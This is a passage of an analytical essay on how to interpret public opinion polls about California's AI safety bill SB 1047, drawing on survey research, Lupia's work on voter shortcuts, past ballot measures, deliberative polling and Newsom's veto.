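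People in the stop-and-think group made about four relevant remarks on each issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two. About 40% raised points on both sides of an issue within a single interview, and about two-thirds did over the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman argued that one dominant consideration usually decided each answer, though they called the evidence inconclusive.

If they were right, a Californian could have believed both that AI companies need watching and that Sacramento regulates too much. A question about biological weapons would bring the first belief to mind, and a question about state bureaucrats would bring up the second. The same person could sincerely have supported the bill in May and opposed it in August.

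Opinions on some subjects are probably harder to move than that. Zaller later acknowledged that the theory in his best-known book, that political elites largely lead public opinion, had left out attitudes that are harder to shape. Opinions about an agency called the Frontier Model Division were almost certainly not among these, but distrust of technology companies could be, since it turned up in surveys with very different purposes.

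### When every provision wins

All eight provisions in AIPI's July poll had more supporters than opponents, but this is weaker evidence that people had thought about the bill than it seems. Opposition never passed 13%, so most of the variation in support came from the share who weren't sure. Supporters and unsure respondents together made up between 87% and 94% for each provision. The results mainly show which provisions were easy to form an opinion about, so a legislator would learn very little from them about which ones voters could do without.

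Majority support for each provision doesn't guarantee majority support for the whole bill, either. The eight opposition figures add up to 75%, so three-quarters of the sample would have objected to something in the bill if no respondent opposed more than one provision, but only 13% if the same people opposed everything. AIPI's published results don't show how much the groups overlapped, or whether anyone disliked a single provision enough to reject the whole bill.

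Brookings describes the same pattern with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. From the start, more people liked its parts than the law as a whole. Most people, including Republicans, supported every main provision except the requirement to buy insurance. Answers also depended on the law's name. In September 2013, just before it took full effect, 37% disapproved of "the Affordable Care Act" and 46% of "Obamacare". Republicans in Congress promised for seven years to repeal the law, but had great difficulty when they tried in 2017. Support for a law's provisions can therefore be a better guide than overall support to how people will react once they have something to lose, a stage SB 1047 never reached.

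### Goals, trade-offs and thresholds

Smith's review lists the features that earlier researchers linked to stable answers. The question should be concrete and close to everyday life, and the issue should matter to the person answering. A *goal* like preventing an AI disaster fits this list fairly well, at least on concreteness. Voters know what a power cut is and can say without expert help that they'd rather avoid one.

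A *trade-off* is harder to measure, because people have to know roughly what they would be giving up. In early August, AIPI asked people to choose between keeping the bill as it was and making it less strict. It paired the first option with taking "a safety first approach" and the second with a possible "chilling effect on innovation", phrases that are closer to slogans than to quantities. To learn how much innovation people would give up, a pollster would have to specify a loss, such as a year's delay for new models, and then vary it, which none of the polls did.

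The bill's *liability standard* changed in August from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". A survey respondent asked to choose between the two would probably pick the phrase that sounded nicer, because they would have about ten seconds and no accident to think about. Juries regularly decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, but they hear days of evidence about a particular accident and get instructions from a judge.

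Someone who doesn't know how much computing power existing models used can't interpret a *computing threshold* of 10^26 operations. A pollster could still have asked whether the law should apply only to the most expensive models or to any model in a high-risk use. Newsom's main stated objection to the bill was about this choice. None of the five questions whose full wording is public asked about it or gave the $100 million limit, so the majorities, however large, neither support nor rebut the reason he gave for the veto.

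### Shortcuts and the insurance measures of 1988

Voters may not need to judge these details if they know who supports and who opposes a measure. In 1988 California's ballot included five competing measures on car insurance, which were long and technical and had no party labels. The insurance industry, trial lawyers and consumer groups spent more than $80 million on the campaigns.

*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) used a survey of voters to examine whether badly informed people could vote as if they were well informed. The survey tested their knowledge of the contents of insurance ballot measures and of the insurance industry's position on each. On Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed, voters who knew neither differed by 49 points from those who knew both. Voters who knew the industry's position but little about the contents differed from those who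 knew both by less than one point.

Across all five measures, the gap was between 0 and 2.5 points for people who had only the shortcut, and between 8 and 49 for people who had neither kind of knowledge. People who knew the contents but not the industry's position were further off than those with only the shortcut, by 6 to 26 points. Lupia's test of knowledge was lenient about guessing, and scoring the answers more strictly widens the gaps for people with only the shortcut to between 3 and 8 points, but the pattern remains. He didn't assign the shortcut at random, so people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways.

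*The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of lecture slides (Lupia 2004), defines a competent voter as one who makes the same choice she would have made with more information. By this standard, respondents to the SB 1047 polls could be competent without having heard of the bill before the survey, as long as learning more would not have changed their answers. None of the polls can establish whether it would have.

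The slides also explain when an endorsement should persuade a listener. In the basic model, a speaker tells a listener that one option is better or worse. A sensible listener believes the speaker only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and might know something she doesn't. Penalties for lying, fact-checking, or seeing the speaker give something up to speak can partly substitute for trust. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins tested this in a study of 1,464 people, some of whom were told where a talk show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, stood on building more prisons. The host's opinion had the most effect on people who thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with him.

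Endorsements can create opinions where there were none. In 1995, the Washington Post told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats supporting repeal and Republicans opposing it. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that YouGov repeated the experiment in Britain. Without any endorsement, 18% gave an opinion, and Labour voters split almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. Labour voters who read that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal opposed it by 24% to 10%, while those who read that some Labour politicians wanted it supported it by 19% to 4%. The samples were small, but the shifts were in the expected directions.

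Voters who used the positions of familiar people and groups as a shortcut for judging SB 1047 could get conflicting cues. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, among those who urged a veto. Many Californians were loyal Democrats who distrusted Google, so they could take Lofgren's opposition as a reason to oppose the bill and Google's as a reason to support it. Apart from one question in the joint poll, the published questions left out such endorsements, so they measured opinion without the information that voters in 1988 seem to have relied on most.

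### A trial run for a campaign

The third reading is that the polls were useful mainly for finding out which arguments worked. Respondents supported the bill when they read about biological weapons and opposed it when they read about fines and lost jobs. Ball's argument about concentrated power did better than AIPI's line about fear mongering. A campaign manager on either side would have found these results useful even if respondents had no opinion beforehand. This reading also fits AIPI's stated aim of shaping opinion as well as measuring it.

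A survey is an easy test for an argument. Lupia points out in his slides that an argument works in real life only if people notice it, remember it and think of it when they make their choice. A survey respondent reads the argument and answers seconds later, usually without seeing an opponent's reply.

Since California adopted the citizens' initiative in 1911, 401 initiatives have reached the ballot and only 35% have passed, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). Voters tend to choose "no" when in doubt, and many look at the lists of supporters and opponents for guidance. Gathering signatures is expensive, so many of the failed measures presumably had encouraging early polls.

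A ballot measure can lose an early lead quickly. Proposition 37, in 2012, would have required labels on genetically modified food. In polls by USC and the Los Angeles Times, it led by 61% to 25% in September but only 44% to 42% in late October, after food and farming companies began advertising heavily against it. It lost with just under 49% of the vote. Proposition 30, in 2022, would have taxed incomes above $2 million to pay for electric vehicles and wildfire prevention. PPIC found 55% of likely voters in favor in September and 41% in October, after Newsom had campaigned against it, and it lost with 42% of the vote.

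Both measures ended up about 12 or 13 points below their September figures. A similar drop from the joint poll's 62% would have left SB 1047 with about 50%, so a referendum might have been close. This is only a rough guide, because the two measures are famous partly for falling so far, and the joint poll had already given respondents one opposing argument. Voters also sometimes pass technical laws, as in 2020, when 56% voted for Proposition 24, a long and complicated data privacy law. But its opponents had little money, while technology companies would probably have spent a great deal against SB 1047.

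How much a referendum forecast should have mattered is also debatable, because the bill was never going to the ballot and the result of a campaign depends on money and advertising as well as opinion. Voters who turn against a measure may have learned about a real flaw or may just have seen a frightening advertisement.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite them to spend a day or more on the subject. Participants read briefing materials that both sides have checked, discuss them in moderated small groups, and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the survey questions again.

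Between 1996 and 1998, electric utilities in Texas used the method with their customers, who had to weigh the cost of power against pollution and reliability. Over eight such polls, the share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The subject was about as technical as SB 1047, yet people still reached clear views on a trade-off that involved cost.

In a deliberative poll on SB 1047, Colson and Ball could have addressed the same few hundred Californians, along with a business lobbyist to make the arguments Ball left out. The discussion could have covered the computing threshold and the meaning of reasonable care. Researchers would have interpreted a change of mind as a finding about the bill, whereas under the trial-run reading it is a finding about a slogan.

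The method costs far more than an online survey and takes months to organize, and a bill can change substantially in that time, as SB 1047 did in August. After a weekend of study, the participants also no longer resemble the public, and a governor has to answer to the voters who didn't take part. Altman (2025), in *Clues From Polling About How Opinion Might Change*, makes a similar point about a federal health bill. He writes that a fair public debate would need more time and media scrutiny of both sides' arguments, but that most people were uninformed, and many were disengaged or heard only one side.

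### The polls and the veto

Newsom's veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduces with comments, doesn't mention polls or what voters wanted. It refers to the public as people the state must protect. Newsom's known remarks while the bill was on his desk are similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him calling it the sort of bill that rarely reaches a governor's desk. In mid-September he worried about its "chilling effect" on the industry.

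The bill's supporters thought the veto went against public opinion. In the statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called the veto evidence of a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action" and blamed the power of the technology industry. If the polls measured a settled preference, she had a point about the disconnect, but it doesn't follow that lobbying caused it. Newsom could have known about the polls but thought the bill was bad policy, or doubted that the majorities would last.

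Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offered KQED another explanation, also speculative and qualified with a "maybe". He said many people in Sacramento couldn't predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and after so many warnings from companies a veto may have seemed the safer choice. If so, officials used the same kind of shortcut as the insurance voters of 1988, except that they seem to have trusted the industry's position instead of voting against it.

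The polls may still have had some influence. AIPI's late-August warning that voters would blame Newsom for an AI disaster didn't prevent the veto, so if it mattered at all, other considerations outweighed it. The legislature's votes don't show whether the polls mattered either, because a bill with popular support can pass for other reasons. Even Wiener had little insight into what mattered to the governor. He told KQED that Newsom's office hadn't engaged with his while the bill was going through the legislature.
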